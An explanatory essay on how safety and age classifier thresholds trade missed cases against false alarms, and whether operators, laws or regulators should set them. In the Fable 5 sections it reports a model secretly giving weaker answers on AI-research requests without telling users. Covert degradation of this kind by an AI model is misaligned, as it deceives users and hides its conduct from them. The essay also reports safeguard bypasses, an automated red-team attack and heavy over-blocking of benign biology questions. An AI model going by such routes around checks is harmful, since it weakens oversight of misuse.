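# Who should set the threshold of a safety or age classifier when its operator profits from missed cases

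## How a threshold trades one error for the other

A safety or age classifier is a program that estimates whether a case belongs to a class its operator means to treat differently, such as an account held by a child, a scam advertisement, or a request to a chatbot for help with something dangerous. Social networks, banks and AI companies run these programs on far more cases than people could review by hand. The program usually outputs a number, and in most cases the operator chooses how high that number must be before the system acts. When the operator earns money from the cases it misses, or saves money by not looking for them, some people would still leave the choice with the operator, some would have the law limit it, and others want an independent body to make it or at least check it.

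Suppose an age classifier gives a social network account a score of 0.6, meaning it estimates a 60% chance that the account belongs to a minor. If the estimate is sound, about sixty of every hundred accounts with this score belong to minors and forty to adults, and the network cannot tell which are which. Restricting all hundred would wrongly restrict about forty adults, while restricting none would leave about sixty minors on a service meant for adults. The score alone does not determine whether 0.6 is high enough to restrict an account.

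The threshold, or operating point, is the score at or above which the system acts. If an account scores 0.6, the system restricts it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Both settings produce mistakes. A missed case (a false negative) is a minor treated as an adult, a scam left running or a dangerous request answered. A false alarm (a false positive) is an adult treated as a minor, an honest advertiser banned or a harmless request blocked. Writers on age checks sometimes swap the two terms because their test looks for adults, so a child who passes is a false positive.

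### One curve, many thresholds

Lowering the threshold catches more minors but restricts more adults, and raising it does the reverse. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this trade-off with breast X-rays. A radiologist who acts on any probability of cancer above 0.05 might find 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With the same skill at reading X-rays, a radiologist who acts above 0.02 instead might find 95 of the cancers but alarm 50 of the healthy women.

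The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of innocent cases flagged, for every possible threshold. *Better Decisions through Science* (2000), by the same three researchers, traces the name to radar in the Second World War, when analysts first used such curves to assess how well equipment distinguished enemy planes from noise. At one end of the curve the classifier flags nothing, and at the other it flags everything. The points in between show all the other pairs of error rates that this classifier can offer.

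The number of people each error affects depends on the base rate as well as the curve. The base rate is the share of all cases that truly belong to the class. Suppose an age classifier had the X-ray figures above and a network ran it on 10,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to minors. The higher threshold misses 200 minors and restricts 1,800 adults. The lower one misses 50 minors and restricts 4,500 adults, so it restricts 18 more adults for each additional minor it catches. If half the accounts belonged to minors, the same change of threshold would catch 750 more minors and restrict 1,500 more adults, or two for each additional minor.

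Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at about one in ten removals and less than one in a thousand posts, which are the same mistakes divided by different totals. By mid-2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the share of removals that were correct at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. None of these figures measures the violating content that the systems left up. Plain accuracy can mislead even more, because a system that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate when one case in a thousand is bad.

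Improving the classifier, unlike moving the threshold, can reduce one error without increasing the other. In an experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, six general radiologists in community hospitals read 118 test cases unaided, then read them again months later with a specialists' checklist and a computed probability of cancer for each case. At the same rate of false alarms, 20 per 100 healthy women, the share of cancers found rose from 67% to 80%. The threshold could instead be set to keep finding 67% of cancers, which would cut false alarms to 8 per 100 healthy women. For 1,000 patients at a referral hospital where 32% have cancer, that is a choice between finding 42 more cancers and raising 82 fewer false alarms. Somebody still has to choose the threshold for a better classifier, and an operator that profits from missed cases could take the whole improvement as fewer false alarms.

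In January 2025, Meta's chief executive announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025) that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down. He acknowledged that this meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff", but said fewer innocent people's posts and accounts would be removed. By the end of March, enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to reduce mistakes. These changes are roughly what a higher threshold should produce, but Meta also switched some systems off and gave others extra signals, so outsiders cannot tell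 how much the threshold contributed.

Meta (2026) reported early tests in which more advanced AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its human review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. This looks like a better trade-off curve, because moving the threshold along the old curve cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. However, these are the company's own tests, and the result covers only one type of content.

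### Where the best threshold comes from

If thresholds trade one error for the other, the right one depends on how bad each error is. Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm, C_FN for the cost of a missed case and p for the probability that the account belongs to a minor. Restricting the account does harm only if the holder is an adult, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the account alone does harm only if the holder is a minor, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Restriction is the better choice when

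(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This standard result follows Elkan's formulation in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), with the cost of correct decisions set to zero. Costs need not be money; Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Only the ratio of the two error costs matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged.

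If the public counts a wrongly restricted adult as a harm of 10 and a missed minor as a harm of 40, the best threshold is 10 / (10 + 40), or 0.20. For the account scored 0.6, leaving it alone has an expected harm of 24 and restricting it an expected harm of 4, so the network should restrict it. It should also restrict an account scored 0.25, even though three in four such accounts belong to adults. Readers who find that harsh disagree with the values of 10 and 40, which determine the threshold.

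Conversely, any threshold t implies a cost ratio, even if the operator never wrote one down. This ratio is how bad a false alarm counts relative to a missed case, and it equals t / (1 − t). At a threshold of 0.20, a false alarm counts as a quarter as bad as a missed case, and at 0.5 the two count equally. Meta required 95% certainty before banning an advertiser for fraud. Taken by itself, that threshold implies that one wrongful ban is as bad as nineteen missed scammers.

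Sometimes the ratio is left over from an earlier use. The thresholds of the approved HIV blood tests were set for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint. *Better Decisions through Science* criticizes keeping those thresholds when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people, for whom a false alarm means fright and further testing. The same comparison of harms applies to much larger decisions than those about a single account, such as whether to release an AI model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that a regulator that considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay should hold the model back once the probability that it is unsafe passes about 1%.

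### The operator's own threshold

An operator that looks only to its own accounts puts different numbers into the same formula. A missed minor does not cost it 40. It costs whatever penalty and lost reputation the operator expects from the miss, F, less the revenue that the minor's account brings in, r. Putting F − r in place of C_FN gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + F − r).

F is an expected value, so a fine that a regulator imposes on one miss in a hundred adds a hundredth of its amount to F. Suppose a false alarm costs the operator 10, the same as it costs the public, while F is 5 and r is 2. A miss then costs the operator a net 3, and its threshold is 10 / (10 + 3), or about 0.77. For the account scored 0.6, restriction now has an expected cost of 4 and inaction an expected cost of 1.8, so the operator does not restrict it.

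| Who bears what | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed case | Threshold | Account scored 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 10 | 40 | 0.20 | restricted |
| Operator, F = 5, r = 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.67 | left alone |
| Operator, F = 5, r = 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.77 | left alone |
| Operator, F = 5, r = 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | left alone |
| Operator, F = 5, r = 5 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | left alone |
| Operator, F = 42, r = 2 | 10 | 40 | 0.20 | restricted |

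Most of the gap between the public's threshold of 0.20 and the operator's 0.77 exists because the operator bears only an eighth of the harm from a missed minor. Taking away its revenue from minors would lower its threshold only to 0.67. To bring the threshold down to 0.20, F has to equal the public harm plus the revenue, which is 42 here. If a regulator finds one missed case in twenty and the operator suffers no reputational loss, the penalty per discovered case would have to be 840.

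When r equals F, a missed case costs the operator nothing overall, so the threshold is 1 and an operator that is less than certain a user is a minor never restricts them. When r exceeds F, even certainty is not a reason to act, because the operator gains by missing the minor. Elkan treats this as a breach of his "reasonableness" conditions, under which a wrong label should always cost more than a right one. If missed cases break that condition, the best policy is to label every case negative. Elkan presents the breach as a sign that the costs were entered incorrectly, but they may be correct for an operator that earns more from missed cases than it loses.

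Revenue also differs from case to case, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out that the rule then gives each case its own threshold. With F at 5, the threshold is 0.69 for an account that brings in 0.5 and 0.95 for one that brings in 4.5. A purely self-interested operator would therefore require the highest scores before acting on the accounts that bring in the most revenue.

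Some operators, however, lose money on missed cases. In Elkan's example of credit card payments, the bank is liable for fraud, so a missed case costs it the whole payment. He assumes that refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, and approving an honest one earns it 2% of the payment. The bank should then refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, and a $100 payment at about 15%. It therefore has a financial interest in flagging payments even when the probability of fraud is low.

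### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation of the 0.20 threshold assumes that a score of 0.20 corresponds to a one-in-five chance. Scores that match real probabilities in this way are called calibrated. Many classifiers rank cases correctly but give them the wrong probabilities, and *To do or not to do* (2021) warns that the cost-based threshold does not work with scores that only rank cases. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common kind, whose scores are too close to 0 or 1 although their ranking tends to be right. The remedy is to try many thresholds on cases with known answers and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

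Calibration can also fail when the base rate changes. Suppose engineers trained the age classifier on equal numbers of minors and adults, and the network then runs it where one account in ten belongs to a minor. Elkan's correction for a new base rate turns the score of 0.6 into a probability of about 0.14. That is below even the public's threshold of 0.20, so the network should leave the account alone. An outsider who sees only that an operator ignores accounts scored 0.6 cannot tell whether the operator is serving its own interest or correcting an inflated score.

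The derivation also assumes that the operator can only restrict an account or do nothing. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker may have several graded actions and can set two or three thresholds. A network could ask for proof of age at a low score and restrict the account only at a high one. If such a request costs an adult 1 instead of 10, and the proof establishes the user's age, the public's threshold for asking is 1 / 41, about 0.02. The operator with F = 5 and r = 2 would ask at 0.25. Their thresholds still differ, but both would ask for proof from the account scored 0.6, which they previously disagreed about. Much of the conflict in the simple model arises because the only action it permits is a blunt one.

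### Levers other than the threshold

An operator can change its error rates substantially without moving its threshold. Recent examples come from Australia, which since December 2025 has required large social networks to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. In March 2026 the online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), reported that platforms had removed or restricted a significant number of accounts, but that a substantial proportion of under-16s still kept accounts, opened new ones or passed the age checks.

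Retries affect both error rates. The regulator found that some children could repeat an age check until they passed, according to AAP's *Probe into tech giants for possible age ban breach*. If a check stops a 15-year-old nine times in ten and each attempt is independent, 41% of 15-year-olds will pass within five attempts and 65% within ten. Repeated attempts by the same person are not fully independent, so the true figures would probably be lower, unless the child changes the lighting or has an older friend take the check. Retries also help misjudged adults. If attempts are independent, an adult whom the check wrongly fails one time in five has less than a 1% chance of failing three times in a row.

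Strike counts work in a similar way. Suppose a platform's classifier catches half the advertisements from an advertiser that runs only scams. On average, one scam gets through before the ban if the platform bans on the first catch, and three get through if it waits for the third. Waiting helps honest advertisers. If the classifier wrongly flags one honest advertisement in a hundred, a business that places a hundred has a 63% chance of at least one strike but only an 8% chance of at least three. A platform could offer this as a sound, though partial, defence of a three-strike rule.

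Review staffing can override the written threshold. If 10,000 accounts score above it and staff can review only 1,000, the working threshold is the score of the thousandth-highest account. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes decisions an operator can make one at a time from those where it can flag only a limited number of cases. The simple cost formula applies to the first kind. Extra layers of review can also increase missed cases. In early 2025, Meta began requiring several layers of review before some removals. If two reviewers must agree, and each independently recognises 80% of violations, together they confirm only 64%.

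The number of missed cases also depends on the default, which is what happens to a case that the system has not checked or cannot decide. An account that no classifier has scored stays open, and if its holder is a minor, it is a missed case. A classifier that catches 90% of minors but runs on only 40% of accounts catches 36% of minors overall. In Australia, the default may have mattered more than any score. Among parents whose children had accounts before the under-16 ban took effect, around seven in ten said that the child still had one on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. Their most common explanation was that the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age, as Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* reported. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when testers opened 50 accounts in July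 with a declared age of 16, nine of ten platforms never asked for proof.

What happens after a flag also matters. AAP reported that some Australian children opened a new account immediately after a platform deactivated their old one. The platform's records can still count each of these children as a minor correctly identified.

In Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules says eSafety*, Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney attributes these gaps to "rational commercial behaviour" rather than accident. He may be right, and the formula shows why a platform might behave this way. But a platform worried mainly about locking out adults would also choose a generous retry policy, and an overstretched one would also have a slow rollout, so outsiders can't tell the motive from the policy.

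### Three ways the money enters

It helps to separate three sums that people tend to group together as the operator's interest. The first, r in the formula, is revenue from misses, such as income from advertising shown to a child or the fee from a scammer's campaign. The operator earns it only when the classifier fails, and it conflicts most plainly with the public's interest.

An operator can also save money earlier, by not running the check that would produce a score. Suppose one account in ten belongs to a minor and a flawless check is available. The check is worth 0.1 × 40 = 4 per account to the public, but only 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3 to an operator with F = 5 and r = 2. If the check costs 1 per account, the public would want it and the operator would skip it. Even with no revenue from missed cases, the check would be worth only 0.5 to the operator, which would still skip it. Such an operator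 could publish a well-chosen threshold and apply it to almost no accounts.

C_FP includes the revenue an operator loses to false alarms, as when an adult gives up at the age check or an honest advertiser takes the budget elsewhere. Meta's *False Positive Volume*, a page on how the company measures its mistakes, lists eroded trust and frustration among the effects of wrongful enforcement. Lost revenue raises the operator's threshold, just as r does. If a false alarm costs the operator 20 instead of 10, its threshold goes from 0.77 to 0.87. But the wronged adult also wants fewer false alarms, so the operator's interest here partly matches theirs. A high threshold is not in itself evidence that an operator is courting minors or scammers.

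The remedies therefore differ. Fines raise F, and a duty to check every account addresses the savings from not looking. A quick appeal that restores access for wrongly restricted adults lowers C_FP. If C_FP fell from 10 to 2 and the fines stayed the same, the operator's threshold would fall from 0.77 to 0.40, and the account scored 0.6 would lose access.

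## The case for letting the operator choose

People who would let the operator set the threshold can accept all of the arithmetic above. They argue that someone has to supply the numbers, notice when they change and answer to the people the system misjudges, and that the company running the classifier does this better than a legislature or regulator could. Their best recent example is Claude Fable 5, an AI model that Anthropic released in June 2026 with safeguards it knew would block many harmless requests.

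### What the operator knows

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company screens for cyberattacks in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a conversation, and passes on any traffic that looks related to cybersecurity. The system then combines the probe's verdict with a second AI model's to decide whether to block the conversation. Outsiders don't see the activations or the traffic, so they don't know the scores or the base rate of attacks. To measure false alarms, Anthropic sampled real cyber-related sessions with two earlier models, which a regulator could not have done without the company's help, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones.

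The operator also sees people trying to get past its safeguards. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false alarms. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described disrupting malicious operations since December 2025, from cyberattacks to scams, and wrote that it had used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The report covers attempts the company caught, so it cannot show how many the company missed.

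Gaining this knowledge means storing business customers' data, which they dislike. In September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the data on the customer's cloud infrastructure and by default leaves any human review to the customer. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention. Anthropic says the new system will still detect misuse, but its staff will see less of the traffic.

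### How fast it can act

What counts as dangerous changes too. In July, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers were trying to tell apart.

| Kind of request | Example | Intended handling in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
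| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The high-risk category included finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find, so it shrinks whenever a competitor releases a better model. By September, Anthropic let any user search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, but still blocked searches of compiled programs, which attackers carry out more often. A regulation that copied the July list would have been out of date in two months.

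An operator can also reassign staff quickly. In the month before the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by transferring people from other teams.

### The Fable 5 launch

On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one).

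Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this band a "safety margin" and made the margin "much larger than in any prior launch". Its posts illustrate the margin with diagrams but give no number.

In biology the company went further and blocked almost everything. It reported that its safeguards as a whole triggered in under 5% of sessions, but that average didn't reflect what a biology student would experience. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unnamed tester describes giving the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered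 all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but if the classifier had ranked questions by danger, a low threshold should have blocked more virology questions than high-school biology ones. The classifier was probably reacting to the subject more than to the risk.

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers of a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which according to Anthropic gave access only to abilities that weaker models already had. Anthropic then worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, and accepted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body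 in the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agreed both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government took the model away for almost three weeks, and users ended up with more false alarms, for a small gain in safety. Defenders of operator discretion can fairly count that against outside control. However, Anthropic is reporting an assessment that favours it, and a government that has just learned of a bypass cannot yet know how serious it is.

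Five weeks later, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) reports that the update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not.

### How a fallback lowers the cost of a false alarm

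When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the user usually gets an answer from a less capable model and a notice of the switch, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch the weaker model was Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A student whose harmless question is flagged still gets a good answer from it.

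In the formula, a fallback reduces C_FP. Suppose refusing a harmless request does 10 units of harm, answering it with the weaker model does 2, and Fable 5's help with a dangerous request does 990. With outright refusals, the best threshold is 10 / (10 + 990), or 1%. With a fallback, it is 2 / (2 + 990), or about 0.2%, so the operator can justify diverting requests that are one-fifth as likely to be dangerous. The fallback also reduces the operator's own costs, because a customer who gets a slightly worse answer is less likely to leave than one who gets none.

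The fallback protects the public only to the extent that the second model is weaker. If Opus 4.8 gave an attacker a tenth of the help that Fable 5 would, flagging a dangerous request would prevent 891 units of harm instead of 990, which hardly changes the threshold. If it gave nine-tenths, flagging would prevent only 99, and the best threshold would rise to about 2%. In August, Anthropic switched the biology fallback to the newer Opus 5, which reduces the harm from a false alarm further but also gives attackers a more capable model.

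The fallback does not always work either, and when it fails, a false alarm is as bad for the user as a refusal. The unnamed tester used Anthropic's coding tool, where a blocked question produced an error message and no answer, and warned that one such error could stop a larger automated job. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that, on one test of computer use, the model scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

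Anthropic can also reduce false alarms by vetting users. Cybersecurity professionals and life scientists can apply for access with looser safeguards. The same request should be less likely to be dangerous when it comes from someone whose work the company has checked, so the company can let it through without changing how it weighs missed cases against false alarms.

### Why a fall in false alarms needs a miss rate beside it

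The August announcement does not include a miss rate. Anthropic says it rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier, consulted internal and external experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, where "generally" could mean 99% of the time or 80%.

Suppose users send 100,000 biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. The launch classifier blocks 99 of the dangerous requests and 90,000 of the harmless ones. After the update, it blocks only 13,500 harmless ones. If the new classifier still catches 99 dangerous requests, total blocks fall by 85% and nobody is less safe. If it catches only 80, total blocks still fall by 85%, because 19 requests are a tiny share of the total. The operator has then accepted 19 more misses in exchange for 76,500 fewer false alarms, or about 4,000 per miss. That would be a good trade-off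 for most kinds of content, but perhaps not where a miss could help someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic has also applied the same percentage to different measures. In August it applied the 85% to all biology-related fallbacks, and in September to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower group. It described its cyber update both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session, although interventions include correct blocks. Part of that drop came from allowing users to search for vulnerabilities in source code. The company had counted blocking such a request as correct in July but counted the request as harmless in September. A policy change like this can reduce interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate and the threshold has not moved.

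For cybersecurity, the *System Card* gives readers much of what they need. Anthropic reports the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flagged, and Fable 5.1 reached the top of the scale. The company also reports that the classifiers blocked defensive work less often than they did for Fable 5. But Anthropic chose the examples, and a test on which a system scores near the maximum cannot show how it handles harder cases. In an outside test, the security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against the model with 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information for two of them.

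The card's table of contents lists no comparable section on how many dangerous biology requests the classifier catches, although Anthropic says that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The company may worry that publishing this figure would help attackers, but it published one for cyberattacks. The biology update may well have been a pure improvement, since the company says it retrained the classifier rather than just moving its threshold. Readers still have to take the catch rate on trust, though it is the half of the result that matters more for safety.

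### Whether Anthropic acted against its own interest

Anthropic gave up revenue for safety when it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier rather than a narrow margin, but it also earned revenue sooner than if it had waited. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back, which would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. Its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Goldman that Anthropic knew some benign requests would be blocked at first but wanted the model out safely "as soon as we could".

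Some of the blocks also protected Anthropic's business. A missed distillation attempt helps a competitor, so the company has a commercial reason to flag too much. It had the same reason to flag requests about cutting-edge AI development. When Fable 5 detected these, it gave weaker answers without telling the user, a safeguard that Anthropic mentioned at launch only deep in a 319-page document. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and justified it by the risk of speeding up AI development, though a commercial motive would have produced the same filter. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

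Critics objected within hours, and about a day after the launch Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it for weak points, while a hidden one can be narrow and make very few mistakes. In the rest of the statement, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company warned that the change would mean more false alarms for a time. Many users evidently preferred a visible filter that made more mistakes to a hidden one that made fewer.

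The episode supports the argument from reputation, since public anger changed the policy faster than any regulator could have. The critics did not object to every restriction. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating but says Anthropic's decision to impose them is "definitely within its power".

Fable 5, though, is a poor example of an operator left to itself. A single missed case could have contributed to a catastrophe that investigators might trace to the company, skilled users complained publicly about false alarms, and the government showed within three days that it could halt sales. In the earlier formula, F was enormous, and even a purely self-interested operator chooses a low threshold when F is large enough. Two changes after the launch, the visible safeguard and the new cyber classifier, increased false alarms,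 and outsiders prompted both. In Anthropic's favour, it kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 in September, when it judged that the model's cyber abilities had grown.

### When nobody complains

The argument that misjudged people complain to the operator applies mainly to false alarms. A blocked user knows about the block and whom to blame. Someone who gets help with an attack does not report it, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Suppose that one false alarm in ten leads to a complaint, but only one missed case in a thousand does. An operator that set its threshold to minimise complaints would act only on scores above 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001), or about 0.99.

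Anthropic has had a miss of this quiet kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months. As Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the chats came from roughly 50,000 people working for outside vendors and skipped the biology classifiers because they were labeled as internal use. The company disclosed the gap itself and still rated the overall risk as low, and nothing suggests that it was saving money. But no contractor had a reason to complain that a filter was missing. By contrast, the hidden limit on AI research angered people with large audiences and lasted about a day. Mowshowitz thinks the company is right to worry mostly about similar gaps it has not found.

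Most missed cases of the kinds in the previous section also lead to no complaint to the operator. A 15-year-old who passes as an adult is pleased, and the parents may not know. A scam victim may complain to the bank and never think about the platform that ran the advertisement. The harm is spread over many people, and no single case threatens the company's survival. By contrast, adults who fail an age check and honest advertisers who lose their accounts complain directly to the operator.

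The remaining arguments for letting the operator choose are its knowledge and speed. OpenAI, which predicts users' ages from their behaviour, can see far more of it than a regulator can, and Meta can point to the same advantages when it defends its enforcement against scam advertisers. These advantages help an operator reach whatever threshold it wants. Anthropic had strong reasons to want a low threshold for Fable 5, because it faced the prospect of catastrophe and a government that could stop sales. An operator whose missed cases are small, scattered and profitable has no such reasons unless it faces a penalty.

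## The case for legal limits and penalties

Supporters of legal limits argue that weighing missed minors against restricted adults is a value judgement. Engineers can measure how many adults a threshold restricts for each minor it catches, but not how many restricted adults one missed minor is worth. Supporters can therefore accept that the operator knows its traffic best and still dispute whether it should be the one to weigh the errors.

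The next premise is that most of the harm from a missed case falls on people outside the company. An analysis in internal Meta documents, which Reuters reviewed in 2025, estimated that European and British laws making the company liable for its users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. Without such laws, the victims and their banks bear most of those losses.

People harmed by missed cases have little influence over the operator, since few of them complain to it and scam victims were never its paying customers. Supporters of legal limits and penalties conclude that a public body should decide how heavily a miss counts relative to a false alarm, or else make the operator pay enough for each miss that its own calculation leads to the threshold the public would choose.

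The law leaves most of private companies' value judgements alone, so the case for legal limits depends mostly on the premise about outsiders. That premise is strong for scam advertising but weaker for Claude Fable 5, where Anthropic also had much to lose from a missed case.

A legislature that accepts the argument could act on it in several ways. It could set the score at which the system must act. It could cap the share of minors who get through and let the operator choose a threshold that meets the cap. It could describe the standard in words, such as "highly effective", and let a regulator or court decide whether the operator has met it. Or it could leave the threshold to the operator and raise F, the operator's expected penalty for a miss.

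### Fixing the score

If a law sets the threshold as a fixed score, the classifier's error rates can still differ greatly from one set of traffic to another. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested simple classifiers that read the internal states of AI models as they process a picture and a question about it. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the harmless requests in one test collection. On a second collection, the same thresholds flagged between 55% and 79.5% of the harmless requests.

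Resetting the thresholds on the new collection brought false alarms back to about 5%. But the classifiers then caught only 6–14% of the dangerous requests, while classifiers trained on that collection caught 34–89%. The study used two small models and very simple classifiers, so commercial systems may perform better on new traffic. A legislator would still have to know which classifier and traffic a numerical limit was for.

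A fixed score is also easy to game. If the law required a network to restrict every account that scores 0.20 or more, the network could square all its scores before comparing them with the limit. An account at 0.40 would then count as 0.16 and stay unrestricted, even though the ranking of accounts would not change.

A fixed number works better when outsiders can measure the score. The Gambling Commission, which licenses betting companies in Great Britain, chose the amount a customer deposits. From August 2024, online operators had to check for signs of financial vulnerability once a customer's net deposits passed £500 in 30 days, and in February 2025 the commission lowered the trigger to £150. Betting companies profit from missed cases because they keep what vulnerable customers lose, but they cannot rescale a measure set in pounds.

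Deposits are a crude score, since a £150 deposit that is trivial to one customer is ruinous to another. The low trigger is easier to defend because the check uses public records, such as bankruptcy orders, and a false alarm does the customer little harm. But a customer can still deposit £700 without reaching the trigger by putting £140 with each of five companies.

### Capping the error rate

New York has capped missed cases in the rules for its SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive feeds and night-time notifications for minors. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the limits, which apply from January 25, 2027. Meta also accepted caps in August 2026 when it settled a lawsuit in which states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Meta denies the allegations. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The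 Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*, 51 attorneys general joined the settlement, and a federal judge made it a binding judgment on August 26.

Both sets of limits apply to the share of minors whom a check passes as adults. The Meta limits differ between methods that other companies sell and methods that Meta builds itself.

| Age of the minor | New York | Meta, bought methods, within a year | Meta, own methods, year one | Meta, own methods, year two |
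|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| 8–12 | 1% | – | – | – |
| 13 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 14–15 | 2% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 16 | 8% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| 17 | 15% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

New York's limits average 1.7% for ages 13 to 15 and 11.5% for ages 16 and 17, assuming the same number of children at each age. Meta's final limits are looser for the younger group and slightly tighter for the older one. The comparison is rough because the two sets of limits exclude different hard cases. Meta's percentages exclude children who circumvent the check, such as by getting an older friend to take it. New York's percentages exclude refusals and inconclusive results, although a further standard counts the inconclusive ones at the same percentages. New York also requires methods to detect at least 98% of circumvention.

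A cap on misses avoids the main faults of a fixed score. When traffic changes, the operator has to move its threshold to stay within the limit, and it gains nothing by squaring the scores. But the cap does not settle how to weigh missed minors against wrongly restricted adults. With a classifier as good as the radiologist in the earlier X-ray example, a 5% cap on missed minors would mean restricting half of all adults. A better classifier could meet the same cap while restricting far fewer, so if a regulator writes 5% into a rule, the number of restricted adults depends on the technology. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2025) raised a related concern about New York's draft rules, asking the state to balance accuracy against availability because some methods have high error rates.

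*Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Bad Deal Teens and All Social Media Users* (2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, points out that the settlement sets no limit on the share of adults wrongly treated as minors. One defence is that Meta loses revenue when it restricts adults, so the law needs to limit only the error Meta profits from, which is treating minors as adults. This is sensible unless the cap on missed minors is so tight that Meta can meet it only by restricting large numbers of adults, because its interest in keeping them then no longer protects them. New York's annual certification of each age-checking method at least measures how often adults are wrongly treated as minors, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*.

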